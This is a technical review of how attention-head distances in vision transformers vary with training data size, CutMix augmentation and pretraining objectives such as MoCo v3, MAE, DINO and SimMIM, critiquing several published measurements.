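In *ViT-P*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) kept the model size constant. They pretrained ViT-B on datasets of different sizes, fine-tuned each copy on CIFAR, and measured the attention distance of every head. Models pretrained on less data had fewer local heads and lower accuracy. The model pretrained on ImageNet-1k had no local heads in its first two layers.

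They also report that longer training produced the same pattern and conclude that underfitting was not the cause. This weakens the explanation based on the number of updates, at least for their models.

This result appears to conflict with Raghu and colleagues' finding that ViT-B learns local heads in its low layers from ImageNet alone. The two results need not contradict each other, because Raghu and colleagues used 32-pixel patches and the ViT-P models may not have. The ViT-P models had also been fine-tuned on CIFAR, which could have changed their heads, and fine-tuning on such a small dataset might do more damage to some initial weights than to others. Still, it is not safe to conclude that ImageNet-1k is large enough for ViT-B to learn local heads and too small for ViT-L.

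Chen and colleagues also tested the idea behind the comparison, which is that local attention is useful but hard to learn from few images. If so, a model that starts out with local heads should benefit most when data are scarce. They added a term $B_{ij}$ to the attention scores before the softmax:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}} + B\right)$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ contain the queries and keys of all tokens. $B_{ij}$ starts at 0 if patch $j$ lies inside a window around patch $i$ and at −100 otherwise, so patches outside the window initially get almost no attention. In the best version, the heads of each layer have windows ranging from 3 by 3 patches to the whole image. Training can change $B$, and weight decay pulls it towards zero, so the restriction fades and heads may become global again.

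When trained from scratch on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100, an ordinary ViT-B reached 76.5% accuracy and the version with fading windows reached 80.6%. Making $B$ depend only on the offset between two patches raised this to 83.2%. As the idea predicts, the gain disappeared on the larger ImageNet-1k, where ViT-B scored 82.1% with the windows and 82.3% without.

In one control, they added $B$ but initialized it to zero everywhere, so that no head began with a restricted window. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 78.6%. About half of the initial gain of 4 points therefore came from adding a learnable term for every pair of patches, and the other half from initializing it in a local form.

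Training settings also have a large effect on ImageNet accuracy. The plain ViT-B/16 that scored 82.3% used the supervised settings published with MAE. Dosovitskiy and colleagues got 77.9% from the same architecture and dataset, even though they tested at a higher resolution, and 84.2% after pretraining on JFT-300M. The better settings therefore raised accuracy by 4.4 points, about 70% of the 6.3-point gain from pretraining on 300 million extra images. An accuracy gap between a model trained on JFT-300M and one trained on ImageNet is thus poor evidence of how much the extra images contributed.

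### Varying the amount of data under one recipe

The cleanest way to test how dataset size affects head locality would be to train one architecture on random subsets of one dataset, with the same settings, and measure the heads in every layer. No published study appears to have done all of this for supervised image models, though several have done part of it.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs on random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million JFT images and on the full dataset, using identical hyperparameters. They stopped each run early, at its best validation accuracy. They reported accuracy for these models but not attention distance. ViT-B/32 was much less accurate than a ResNet requiring similar compute when trained on 9 million images, but more accurate when trained on 90 million or more.

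Raghu and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of JFT data. They used centred kernel alignment, as in their ResNet comparison, to measure how similar each layer's representations were to those of a model trained on the full dataset. With 3% of the data, the lower layers were already very similar, but the higher layers needed much more data to reach that similarity, especially in ViT-L/16.

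This can be consistent with the claim that lower layers need large datasets to learn local heads, because 3% of JFT-300M is still about 9 million images, seven times the size of ImageNet-1k. The two findings would both hold if the lower layers settle somewhere between 1.3 and 9 million images. Similar representations also don't guarantee similar attention distances, since each layer's output includes what the previous layers passed on.

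The result complicates the link between local heads and accuracy. With 9 million training images, ViT-B/32 was far less accurate than the ResNet, although the low layers of such models already resembled those of models trained on the full dataset. Most of the accuracy gap at that scale must therefore come from higher layers, where local heads are not the issue.

Smaller subsets would be more informative, and in *ConViT*, d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained a small ViT on fractions of ImageNet-1k. They took the same fraction of images from each class, kept the hyperparameters fixed, and used the DeiT recipe, a set of training methods that lets a ViT do well on ImageNet without extra data. They reported how accuracy changed with the fraction, but not how attention distance changed. However, they say that ordinary ViTs acquire local attention naturally, and their models were trained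 on ImageNet alone. This is hard to reconcile with a general need for hundreds of millions of images.

Medical images provide evidence from much smaller datasets. In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) trained DeiT-S, a ViT with 22 million parameters, on five datasets ranging from 3,662 eye photographs to 327,680 patches of lymph node tissue. They used the same training procedure throughout but varied the starting weights. Some models started with weights pretrained on ImageNet, and others with random weights that had the same mean and variance in each layer as the pretrained ones. This preserves the scale of the pretrained weights but discards everything else learned in pretraining.

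After training on medical images, the models that started from pretrained weights had a mixture of local and global heads in their early layers, while those that started from random weights had not learned to attend locally. Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that even the largest public medical datasets may be too small to teach a ViT local attention.

That reading is reasonable, but the local heads in the successful models came from ImageNet, so ImageNet alone was enough to produce them in DeiT-S. The medical training also used only colour changes, flips and crops, while the DeiT recipe includes stronger augmentation. The medical images differ from ImageNet in content as well as number. Any of these differences could explain the failure to learn local heads.

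Matsoukas and colleagues also transferred pretrained weights to only the first few layers and initialized the rest randomly. Accuracy rose sharply when the early layers had pretrained weights, but little more once about half the layers had them. They suggest that reuse of local features might explain this. However, transferring a layer transfers all its weights, including those of its global heads, so the experiment shows that early layers matter but doesn't isolate the effect of their local heads.

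The only direct evidence that attention distances change with more pretraining data comes from outside image classification. *ExpPoint-MAE* (2023) pretrained masked autoencoders on point clouds, which are sets of points in three-dimensional space. With ShapeNet alone, all heads in the first two layers attended globally. With a second dataset, CC3D, added, all heads attended globally only in the first layer, and some heads in early layers became more local. The direction of this change agrees with Raghu and colleagues, but the task, input and objective differ, and CC3D adds new kinds of shapes as well as more shapes.

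### Local heads from 40,000 images with CutMix

Santiago Toledo and Martínez report that changing only the augmentation on a small dataset can produce local heads, which would mean that local heads do not require a large dataset.

Their ViT has 8 layers of 8 heads each and 2.4 million parameters, about 1/36 as many as ViT-B. They trained it from scratch on three small datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. They set aside a fifth of each training set for validation, which left 40,000 images for each CIFAR dataset and 80,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. They chose the patch size so that every image became a grid of 8 by 8 patches, which makes the distances comparable across datasets.

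The baseline recipe used random crops and horizontal flips. The modern recipe added three techniques. AutoAugment applies combinations of geometric and colour changes that an earlier automated search found to work well. On Tiny-ImageNet, simple colour changes replaced it. Label smoothing, in this recipe, moves 5% of the target probability from the correct class to the others. CutMix combines two training images into one.

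To apply CutMix, the training program cuts a rectangle out of image $x_B$ and pastes it over the same area of image $x_A$. It mixes the labels in proportion to the areas:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda\, y_A + (1-\lambda)\, y_B$$

$M$ is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of $x_A$ that remains visible. If a rectangle from a picture of a lorry covers 16 of the 64 patches in a picture of a rabbit, the target is 75% rabbit and 25% lorry. Santiago Toledo and Martínez applied this to each batch with probability 0.6 and chose the rectangle's size at random. They measured attention distances with all augmentation turned off.

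The modern recipe improved accuracy on all three datasets and reduced the attention distance of the most local head. Distances are fractions of the grid's diagonal, and uniform attention has a distance of about 0.42.

| Dataset | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, modern | Lowest head distance, baseline | Lowest head distance, modern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.5% | 84.8% | 0.317 | 0.199 |
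| CIFAR-100 | 48.5% | 63.4% | 0.316 | 0.008 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 34.9% | 41.9% | 0.301 | 0.244 |

The effect on CIFAR-100 is much weaker than the other two. A score of 0.199 is about two patch widths, and 0.244 is about two and a half. Those heads are more local than before, but on a grid only eight patches wide they still attend well beyond neighbouring patches.

To find out which technique was responsible, Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained a model on CIFAR-100 with each of the eight combinations.

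| CutMix | AutoAugment | Label smoothing | Accuracy | Lowest head distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 48.5% | 0.316 |
| No | No | Yes | 49.2% | 0.315 |
| No | Yes | No | 55.2% | 0.254 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 55.6% | 0.210 |
| Yes | No | No | 55.1% | 0.021 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 55.1% | 0.024 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 60.3% | 0.009 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 63.4% | 0.008 |

Every model trained with CutMix had a head at 0.024 or below, while the lowest head in any other model was at 0.210 or above. The gap is large enough that CutMix is very likely its main cause on this dataset, even though each combination was run only once.

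Santiago Toledo and Martínez also say that AutoAugment has no independent effect on locality, but their results make this doubtful. Adding AutoAugment lowered the minimum in all four pairs of otherwise identical runs, for example from 0.315 to 0.210 with label smoothing. These changes are much smaller than those from CutMix and may be due to chance, but they are all in the same direction. Label smoothing has no consistent effect.

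The table also shows, more clearly than any comparison between JFT-300M and ImageNet, that a more accurate model is not necessarily a more local one. Adding only CutMix to the small ViT baseline raised accuracy to 55.1% and produced a strongly local head. Adding only AutoAugment raised accuracy by nearly 7 points, to 55.2%, without producing one. Local heads may still be useful, since CutMix might help because of them while AutoAugment helps in some other way.

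### How CutMix might produce local heads, and how far the result goes

Santiago Toledo and Martínez propose that CutMix forces the network to classify from part of an image. Distant patches may come from a different image, so early layers do better to extract information from each patch's surroundings. In the example above, a first-layer head with uniform attention would blend the rabbit with the lorry in every token. A head that attends to nearby patches would mix the two only near the edges of the rectangle, and later layers could then group the patches that belong together.

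This is plausible but untested. CutMix hides part of one image and inserts part of another, and either could be responsible. The ablation doesn't include covering a rectangle with grey, which would test the effect of hiding alone. It also doesn't include blending two images over their full area, which would keep the mixed labels but remove the boundary between regions.

The most local head also looks less like a convolution than Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest. On an 8 by 8 grid, the nearest other patch is at a distance of about 0.101 on their scale. The head's mean distance is 0.008, so it must give the query patch at least 92% of its weight on average. Its entropy, equivalent to about 1.2 patches, is consistent with this. A 3 by 3 convolution is useful because it combines a position with its neighbours, whereas this head mostly returns a patch's own content. It is a strict local head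 in Walmer and colleagues' terms.

The head with the shortest distance may also be unusual within its own model. The headline figure is the minimum over 64 heads, so a single head can determine it, and this head stands apart from the rest in the plot of distance against entropy. All first-layer heads in the CIFAR-100 model had shorter distances under the modern recipe, so the effect is not limited to this one. But an average for each layer would describe the change better than the minimum.

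The model is tiny, each condition has one random seed, and the full ablation covers only CIFAR-100. The last limit matters because absolute distance cleanly separates runs with and without CutMix on CIFAR-100, but not across datasets. The lowest distance with CutMix on Tiny-ImageNet was 0.244, higher than the 0.210 that one CIFAR-100 model reached without CutMix. The number of classes doesn't explain the pattern either, because the strong effect appears with 100 classes but not with 10 or 200.

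Models trained with CutMix may also have trained for longer, giving them more time to develop local heads. Each CIFAR run stopped when validation accuracy had not improved for 20 epochs, and stronger augmentation usually delays that point. But AutoAugment probably extended training too, and it did not produce a strongly local head, so longer training is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

A DeiT trained on CIFAR may be a counterexample. Chen and colleagues mention that it did not show local attention, and DeiT's published recipe includes CutMix. If that model followed the recipe, CutMix is not always enough to produce local attention, and it may work less well in larger models.

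Models trained on JFT-300M developed local heads even though the training settings that Dosovitskiy and colleagues list for that dataset do not include CutMix. CutMix is therefore at most one of several ways to produce local heads.

### Is there enough data for the size of the model?

Santiago Toledo and Martínez take the earlier results to show that local heads appear when a model has enough data for its capacity. This would explain why ViT-B/32 learned them from ImageNet and ViT-L/16 did not. Dividing the number of parameters by the number of training images is a rough way to check this.

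On ImageNet-1k, ViT-B/32 has about 66 parameters per image, ViT-L/16 about 236 and ViT-H/14 about 490. On JFT-300M, the two larger models have about 1 and 2 parameters per image. So far, the models with local heads are those with fewer parameters per image, as the explanation predicts.

The small ViT does not fit the pattern. It has about 60 parameters per image on CIFAR-100 and 30 on Tiny-ImageNet, both below the ratio for ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, yet it had no local heads on either dataset under the baseline recipe. Adding CutMix on CIFAR-100 produced local heads with the same parameter count and the same 40,000 images. The ViT-P result does not fit either, because ViT-B on ImageNet-1k has the same ratio whether or not its first two layers contain local heads.

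Parameters per image is a crude measure because it ignores how varied the images are and how often the network sees each one. CutMix greatly increases the variety of the inputs, so it could be seen as a substitute for more data. But what it has in common with large datasets is more specific than greater variety, because AutoAugment also increases variety and had much less effect on distance.

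## Head distances under six pretraining methods

Dosovitskiy et al. and Raghu et al. found mostly global heads in the late layers of the supervised models they measured. Walmer et al. compared one architecture trained with full supervision, CLIP, DINO, MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT. In the last layers, the models trained with the first four methods have only global heads. Those trained with MAE and BEiT, the two methods that predict hidden patches, keep a mixture of local and global heads.

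### Six ViT-B/16 models on the same images

Walmer and colleagues measured all six models on the same 5,000 images, 100 from each of 50 ImageNet categories, so differences between the profiles must come from how the models were built and trained.

In all six models, the first layers contain many global heads, and the average distance then falls around layers 3 to 6. In later layers, the average rises again under full supervision, CLIP, DINO and MoCo v3. It stays lower in MAE and BEiT, where heads in the same late layer can have very different distances. These two masked models keep local heads in layers where the other four have none, but summaries of this result sometimes wrongly suggest that they become local throughout.

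A head that always attends to the middle of the image could also have a short mean distance. The offset heads, which attend at a fixed displacement from the query, are better evidence that the late heads of masked models are local. In the other four models, offset heads typically occur only in the first three to six layers, but in MAE and BEiT they also occur deeper, for example in layer 11 of MAE.

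The appendix extends the comparison to 20 released models, from ViT-S to ViT-H, with patches of 8 to 32 pixels. Within each training method, the profiles have much the same shape at every size. In MAE models, distances in the late layers stay low from ViT-B to ViT-H. In supervised, CLIP, DINO and MoCo v3 models, distances start high, dip and rise again. The appendix concludes that the order of local and global processing depends mainly on the training method, and that model size and patch size have little effect.

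Raghu and colleagues found no local heads in the lowest layers of a ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet alone, while the smaller ViT-B/32 had some. These results seem to conflict with those above, but the supervised ViT-L/16 in the appendix was first trained on ImageNet-21k, so the collection contains no large supervised model trained on so little data.

Two large MAE models pretrained only on ImageNet-1k, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, have offset local heads in layer 7 and layer 11 respectively. A large ViT can therefore learn local heads from relatively few images if its task is to reconstruct hidden patches.

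### Global heads with different attention maps

The four models with only global heads in their last layers differ in what those heads attend to. Walmer and colleagues averaged the class token's attention maps over their images and found centred blobs in the late layers of DINO and MoCo v3. These heads tend to follow the main object, which photographers usually place near the middle. The late heads of the supervised model and CLIP instead attend to a few scattered patches, and the same patches recur across heads and layers. Patch tokens also show this pattern.

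Mean attention distance can rank these patterns misleadingly. If every query in an image attends to the same patch, and over many images that patch is equally likely to be anywhere on the grid, the average distance is exactly that of uniform attention. This is well above the distance for a head fixed on the centre. A head fixed on arbitrary patches can therefore look more global than one that follows the main object, although neither gathers information evenly from the whole image.

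### DeiT, MoCo v3 and SimMIM on three measures

Xie, Geng and colleagues used distance, entropy and the KL divergence between heads to compare three ViT-B models: DeiT (supervised), MoCo v3 and SimMIM.

DeiT attends locally in its lower layers and more globally in its higher ones, and MoCo v3 behaves very similarly. SimMIM has both local and global heads in every layer. Its average distance resembles that of DeiT's lower layers and falls slightly with depth. Supervised training and SimMIM differ in a similar way in Swin-B, a transformer that restricts attention to windows of nearby patches.

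Attention entropy divides the methods in the same way. In DeiT and MoCo v3, some heads in the lower layers concentrate their attention on very few patches, while most heads in the higher layers spread it widely. SimMIM has both focused and broad heads at every depth.

In DeiT and MoCo v3, the KL divergence between heads shrinks with depth and almost disappears in the last three layers. The heads in those layers have nearly the same attention map for a given query, though the maps may still differ between queries. In SimMIM, the divergence between heads stays large in every layer.

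DeiT's broad late attention seems to conflict with the scattered patches in Walmer and colleagues' supervised model. This may be because the two supervised models differ in data and training recipe, or because a head can show both patterns. If a head gives half its weight to five patches and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 191, its entropy is still 78% of the maximum. The head would count as broad, even though the five patches would stand out on a map.

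Xie and colleagues find the resemblance between MoCo v3 and DeiT understandable, because MoCo v3's high linear-probing accuracy suggests that its final features are similar to those of a supervised model. That explanation is incomplete, because when they used centred kernel alignment to compare the layers within each model, they found that features were very similar across layers in MoCo v3 and SimMIM but differed much more in DeiT.

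Walmer and colleagues report a similar mismatch in the last layer, where MAE's patch tokens closely resemble those of DINO and MoCo v3 despite the difference in attention. A model's attention profile evidently doesn't determine how its features compare with those of other models.

Both studies publish their distances as plots, so the next table describes the profiles in words and gives approximate layer ranges. The first six rows come from Walmer and colleagues and the last three from Xie and colleagues.

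| Model | Pretraining images | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervision | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | Mixed, many global heads | Dip around layers 3–6, then a rise | Only global heads |
| CLIP | 400 million captioned web images | Mixed, many global heads | Dip around layers 3–6, then a rise | Only global heads |
| DINO | ImageNet-1k | Mixed, many global heads | Dip around layers 3–6, then a rise | Only global heads |
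| MoCo v3 | ImageNet-1k | Mixed, many global heads | Dip around layers 3–6, then a rise | Only global heads |
| MAE | ImageNet-1k | Mixed, many global heads | Dip around layers 3–6, average stays lower | Local and global heads |
| BEiT | ImageNet-1k | Mixed, many global heads | Dip around layers 3–6, average stays lower | Local and global heads |
| DeiT | ImageNet-1k | More local | Increasingly global | Global, with similar heads |
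| MoCo v3 | ImageNet-1k | More local | Increasingly global | Global, with similar heads |
| SimMIM | ImageNet-1k | Local and global heads | Local and global heads | Local and global heads, average slightly lower |

### The disagreement about early layers

The two studies agree about late layers but describe the early ones differently. Xie and colleagues call the lower layers of DeiT and MoCo v3 local and say this matches the original ViT results. Walmer and colleagues find more global heads in the initial layers of every model and shorter distances afterwards, and contrast this with the findings of Raghu and colleagues.

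These findings probably differ less from those of Raghu and colleagues than they appear to. Raghu and colleagues reported a mixture of local and global heads in the lowest layers, and such a mixture can include many global heads. A dip at the same relative depth in a 24-layer ViT-L would fall at roughly layers 5 to 12, which they did not plot.

The conflict with Xie and colleagues is harder to explain, because they plotted every layer and both studies include MoCo v3 with ViT-B. The checkpoints may be the same, in which case neither the objective nor the training data can explain the conflict. The test images could differ, but another sample of ordinary photographs probably wouldn't reverse the order of the layers.

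Averaging and wording more likely explain the discrepancy between the two descriptions. Suppose six heads in layer 1 have a distance of 0.10 and the other six have 0.55, while all twelve heads in layer 4 have a distance of 0.30. The most local heads would be in layer 1, but the average distance would dip from 0.325 in layer 1 to 0.30 in layer 4. "Lower layers" may also mean the whole first half of the network, which would include the dip. Both descriptions could therefore be right, but confirming this would require comparing the two sets of distances.

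Input size may also distort measurements of first-layer attention. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) measured how much of DINOv2's attention stays within objects and how much goes to other objects or the background, and found that all of these quantities spiked in the first layer. The paper suggests that the spike may be an artefact of interpolating the position encodings, since DINOv2 was pretrained on images of 518 pixels a side but tested on images of 224. Interpolation cannot explain the global early heads of MoCo v3, because that model was pretrained on 224-pixel crops and Walmer and colleagues tested it at the same size.

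It is safest to say that the early layers contain both local and global heads, and that the average distance does not necessarily increase steadily with depth. Anyone claiming that a model "starts local" should specify whether they mean its most local heads or the layer average.

### Which comparisons isolate the objective

In Walmer and colleagues' comparison, neither CLIP nor the supervised model was trained on exactly the same data as any other model, so comparing either one with another model can't separate the effect of the training objective from the effect of the data.

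The other four models were all pretrained on ImageNet-1k. DINO and MoCo v3 compare views of an image, while MAE and BEiT are masked methods. All four pairings of a view-comparing method with a masked one show the difference in late layers.

Unlike these pairs, Xie and colleagues' models include a supervised model trained on ImageNet-1k, DeiT. SimMIM was trained on the same images by filling in hidden patches instead of using labels, and its heads in the late layers differ from DeiT's. MoCo v3's heads are similar to DeiT's, even though MoCo v3 was trained on those images without labels.

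The dataset is therefore a poor explanation for the difference in late layers. The models with only global heads in their late layers were trained on datasets of 1.3 million to 400 million images, while masked models kept local heads when trained on the same images as DINO and MoCo v3. Dataset differences are a more serious confound for finer comparisons, such as whether CLIP's heads are more global than DINO's.

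Augmentation alone does not explain the difference either. CLIP, like MAE, used only cropping but still ended with global heads, while BEiT changed colours during training and kept local heads. CutMix had a large effect in the small supervised models of Santiago Toledo and Martínez, so augmentation may still change the distances within a method.

BEiT's relative position term might favour local heads, but MAE keeps local heads without one.

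The late-layer difference may not persist after fine-tuning, though the evidence comes from ViT-Tiny, a much smaller model. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022) found that MoCo v3 gave ViT-Tiny more global and broader attention than MAE did, as in the larger models. After fine-tuning, the MAE model's attention was very similar to that of a DeiT trained with labels, except in the middle layers, where it remained more local and concentrated.

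If this also holds for ViT-B, adapting the pretrained encoder to classification removes part of the late-layer difference. *An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2024) also reports more global attention after MoCo v3 than after MAE. The two papers share much of their wording and probably their models, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

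In ViT-Tiny, several of the first layers also had a narrower range of distances and entropies under MoCo v3 than under MAE. The objective may therefore affect the early layers of small models more than Walmer and colleagues' profiles suggest.

Even in the clean pairs, masked methods differ from DINO and MoCo v3 in two ways: they use a patch-level loss and they hide part of the input. Comparing them therefore cannot establish which difference keeps the late heads local.

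### DINOv3 and other recent models

These models all date from about 2021. Nobody seems to have published a full head distance profile for the released versions of DINOv2 or DINOv3, or for SigLIP 2 or Perception Encoder, two recent image encoders trained on captioned images. One may exist in an appendix, but the available evidence is indirect.

The closest substitute is *Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026), which trained ViT-L/16 models from scratch on ImageNet-1k with recipes adapted from DINOv3 and MAE. It measured distance, entropy and NMI on 12,419 images. The DINOv3 recipe belongs to both families of objective because it combines DINO's image-level loss with iBOT, a loss for which the student predicts the teacher's output at masked patches.

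In their standard DINOv3 model, the average distance falls to its minimum around layer 11 of 24, where attention also depends strongly on the query, and then rises. Walmer and colleagues' DINO profile has a similar dip and rise at a similar relative depth. Masked inputs and a patch-level loss evidently don't keep the average distance low through the last layers when training also includes an image-level loss. But these are layer averages, so the last layers could still contain a few local heads.

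This is one model trained for about 200 epochs on 1.3 million images, whereas the released DINOv3 models were trained on a far larger collection. The MAE model in the same study was trained for about 160 epochs with a different batch size, so the two models differ in more than their objective. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues report that the MAE model's layers vary but show no clear sequence of local and global phases.

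The study mainly tested training that starts with four layers and repeatedly inserts copies of existing layers until the model has 24. DINOv3 models grown this way were most local around layers 3 to 6 instead of layer 11, but the best of them improved linear-probing accuracy by only a third of a percentage point. In a grown MAE, attention followed a four-layer cycle, broad in the first layer of each group and most local in the third. The cycle was still present after 500,000 training steps, 450,000 of which came after growth ended.

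The models trained with and without growth had the same objective, images and final architecture. The depth at which attention becomes local therefore depends partly on the training procedure, and a dip at layers 3 to 6 is not a fixed property of any objective. This is also a reason to be careful when interpreting small differences between released models, because their training procedures differ in many ways that published profiles do not control for.

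Unlike the older models, DINOv3 also uses rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the patch's row and column. The score between two patches then depends directly on their offset, in every layer. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* reports distances for a few selected heads in the later half of DINOv3, but not for the whole model. A difference in head distance between DINO and DINOv3 could come from this encoding, the added patch loss or the larger dataset.

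There is even less evidence on SigLIP 2. *CoME-VL* (2026) shows attention maps for SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 layer by layer, but it averages the heads and gives no distances. Such maps can show which objects a layer attends to, but the averaging would hide a local head.

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) used a different measurement, which gives a better idea of what some late heads in recent models do. It examined eight ViT-B models, including DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2. For each query patch, it computed the centre of the attention map. It then tested whether two patches of the same object had closer centres than two patches of different objects in the same category. The pairs were matched for distance and direction, so a head could not score well just by attending to nearby patches.

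In one DINOv2 head, in layer 10 of 12, patches from different parts of the same person attended to the same location, but matching parts of different people did not. When the experimenters pasted identical copies of a zebra into a scene, the patches in each copy attended to a separate location, which moved when that copy was moved. The head's attention therefore depends on which object the query belongs to, although it is not local in the sense of attending to neighbouring patches. Its mean attention distance would vary with the size and position of the objects.

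The heads in this result were selected for having the same attention map for all queries, so the result doesn't show how common such heads are. The strongest ones in DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE were in the last layers, while no head stood out in the supervised model. Long attention distances in DINOv2's late layers would therefore not show that every head there behaves this way.

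## Contrastive learning and self-distillation: late heads that ignore the query position

MoCo v3 and DINO both end with layers in which every head is global, but a long attention distance doesn't show whether a head's attention map depends on the query. Park and colleagues found that in the late heads of MoCo v3, query patches in different parts of an image have almost the same attention map, which usually follows the outline of an object. This holds across the heads of a layer.

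They call this an attention collapse into homogeneity. It concerns the patches within one image, and it occurs in models that classify images well. "Collapse" more often means a failure of self-supervised training in which the network produces the same output for every image. That kind of collapse reduced DINO's accuracy on ImageNet to 0.1% when Caron and colleagues removed its slowly updated teacher.

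Homogeneous attention is also easy to mistake for uniform attention, but uniformity is a much stronger claim. There is good evidence that MoCo v3's late heads are close to homogeneous, but only weak evidence that they are uniform, and some evidence suggests they are not.

### MoCo v3 against SimMIM

Park and colleagues compared attention on ImageNet's validation images in two ViT-B/16 models pretrained on ImageNet-1k, one with MoCo v3 and one with SimMIM. The MoCo v3 model had longer attention distances, and the gap was widest in the later layers. Its NMI in those layers was also far lower than the SimMIM model's, so its attention maps depended much less on the query patch.

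The same pattern appeared in ViT-Tiny, ViT-S and ViT-B. After fine-tuning on labels, MoCo v3 still generally had lower NMI than SimMIM, but the gap narrowed because SimMIM's late heads had become less dependent on the query.

A head can have a low NMI without ignoring the query. Suppose an image contains two objects that each cover half of the 196 patches, and each patch attends evenly to all the patches of its own object. This head separates the objects perfectly, yet its NMI is only $\ln 2/\ln 196$, or about 0.13. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, which gives such a head little to separate. Crowded scenes would therefore be a stricter test of whether MoCo v3's late heads ignore the query entirely or only its position within an object.

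### What identical maps do to the tokens

If a head has the same map for every query, its weights no longer depend on $i$, and $A_{ij}$ becomes $a_j$. The head's output for every patch is then the same vector, $c = \sum_j a_j v_j$. If all heads in a layer behave this way, the attention step adds one constant vector to every token:

$$x_i' = x_i + c, \qquad x_i' - x_k' = x_i - x_k$$

Here $c$ also includes the layer's final linear map. All the tokens move by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change. The vector $c$ varies from image to image because it summarises the patches that the heads attend to.

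Park and colleagues saw nearly this behaviour when they plotted an image's 196 patch tokens before and after attention. The tokens all moved together in MoCo v3 but separately in SimMIM. The comparison is not like-for-like, because the plots show MoCo v3's last layer and SimMIM's first, which Park's team considers the most important layers for each method.

Their measurements across all layers are more convincing. They used singular values, which describe how far a cloud of points extends in its main directions. In MoCo v3, most layers greatly increased the spread between images but hardly increased the spread of tokens within an image, and some reduced the spread within an image. SimMIM showed roughly the opposite.

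This helps explain why a linear classifier does well on MoCo v3's features. The late layers add a summary of the image to every token, and the summaries of different images lie far apart. The shared summary also fits the MoCo v3 paper's finding that averaging the patch tokens worked almost as well as using the class token.

Park and colleagues then used cosine similarity to compare the outputs of different heads, the tokens before and after an attention step, and the tokens at different positions in an image. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the later layers, all three similarities were higher in MoCo v3 than in SimMIM.

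Cosine similarity between tokens needs careful interpretation, because adding the same vector to every token can raise it without removing any information. For example, the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a similarity of 0.96 but are still $\sqrt{2}$ apart. The added vector can still affect later computation, because the network rescales each token before the next step. Scaling these two tokens to length 1, for instance, would reduce the distance between them to a fifth of the original.

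The late tokens of MoCo v3 evidently share a large common part but keep usable local differences, so Park and colleagues' conclusion that the model loses the ability to distinguish tokens is too strong. Walmer and colleagues tested how well frozen patch tokens can track objects through a video, given the objects' outlines in the first frame. This is impossible if the tokens of an object and its background are the same. MoCo v3's tokens from layer 11 scored 0.61, the best result among the six ViT-B/16 models, while MAE's best layer scored 0.54 and BEiT's 0.58.

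The similarity between heads is a separate finding. Two heads with identical attention maps can still return different information, because each has its own value projection. Heads are redundant only if their outputs are also similar, so it was useful to compare the outputs as well as the attention maps.

### Adding heads or layers to MoCo v3

If heads in a layer do nearly the same thing, adding more of them should bring little new information. Park and colleagues tested this by comparing models of different sizes. From ViT-S to ViT-B, the heads of SimMIM became more diverse, but those of MoCo v3 hardly did. ViT-L has twice as many layers as ViT-B, but in MoCo v3 the additional layers changed the tokens little, and Park and colleagues describe them as redundant.

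The comparison of head diversity may be flawed. A standard ViT-S has 6 heads per layer and ViT-B has 12, but Walmer and colleagues note that the released MoCo v3 version of ViT-S has 12. Park and colleagues trained their own ViT-S with what they call the official configuration. If that configuration includes the 12 heads, their MoCo v3 ViT-S and ViT-B have the same number of heads per layer, which would help explain why head diversity barely changed between them.

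The comparison between depths is also flawed, because ViT-L was trained for only 100 epochs and, for lack of memory, with a quarter of the batch size of the other models. MoCo v3 takes its negative examples from the batch, whereas SimMIM reconstructs each image separately, so the smaller batch probably put MoCo v3 at a disadvantage. The redundancy may be real, but these results don't show whether more training or a larger batch would change it.

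### Is the collapsed attention also uniform?

A head with homogeneous attention, which is the same for every query, adds the same vector to every token. That vector is an average over the whole image, including the background, if the attention is also uniform, but an average over just the dog if every query attends to the same dog-shaped region.

NMI is zero in both cases, and mean attention distance can't reliably separate them either. For a homogeneous head, the distance simplifies to

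$$D = \sum_j a_j r_j$$

where $r_j$ is the average distance from all query patches to patch $j$. On a 14 by 14 grid, $r_j$ ranges from about 86 pixels for the four central patches to 161 for a corner patch. The distance therefore depends only on how near the centre the head puts its weight.

*Keypoint Aware Masked Image Modelling* (Krishna and Subramanyam, 2024) reports attention distances in pixels for three ViT-B models. One is KAMIM, the paper's variant of SimMIM, which gives more weight in the loss to patches with many corners and similar distinctive points. The last column of the table gives the distance for uniform attention, calculated for each image size.

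| Model | Image size (pixels) | Mean distance in the last layer (pixels) | Uniform attention (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 224 | 118 | 116.5 |
| SimMIM | 192 | About 64 | 99.8 |
| KAMIM | 192 | 99.6–100.0 (range over all layers) | 99.8 |

The attention distance in MoCo v3's last layer is within 2 pixels of the value for uniform attention, but many non-uniform attention maps would give a similar distance. For example, a head that gives 57% of its weight to the four central patches and 43% to one corner patch also has a distance of about 118 pixels.

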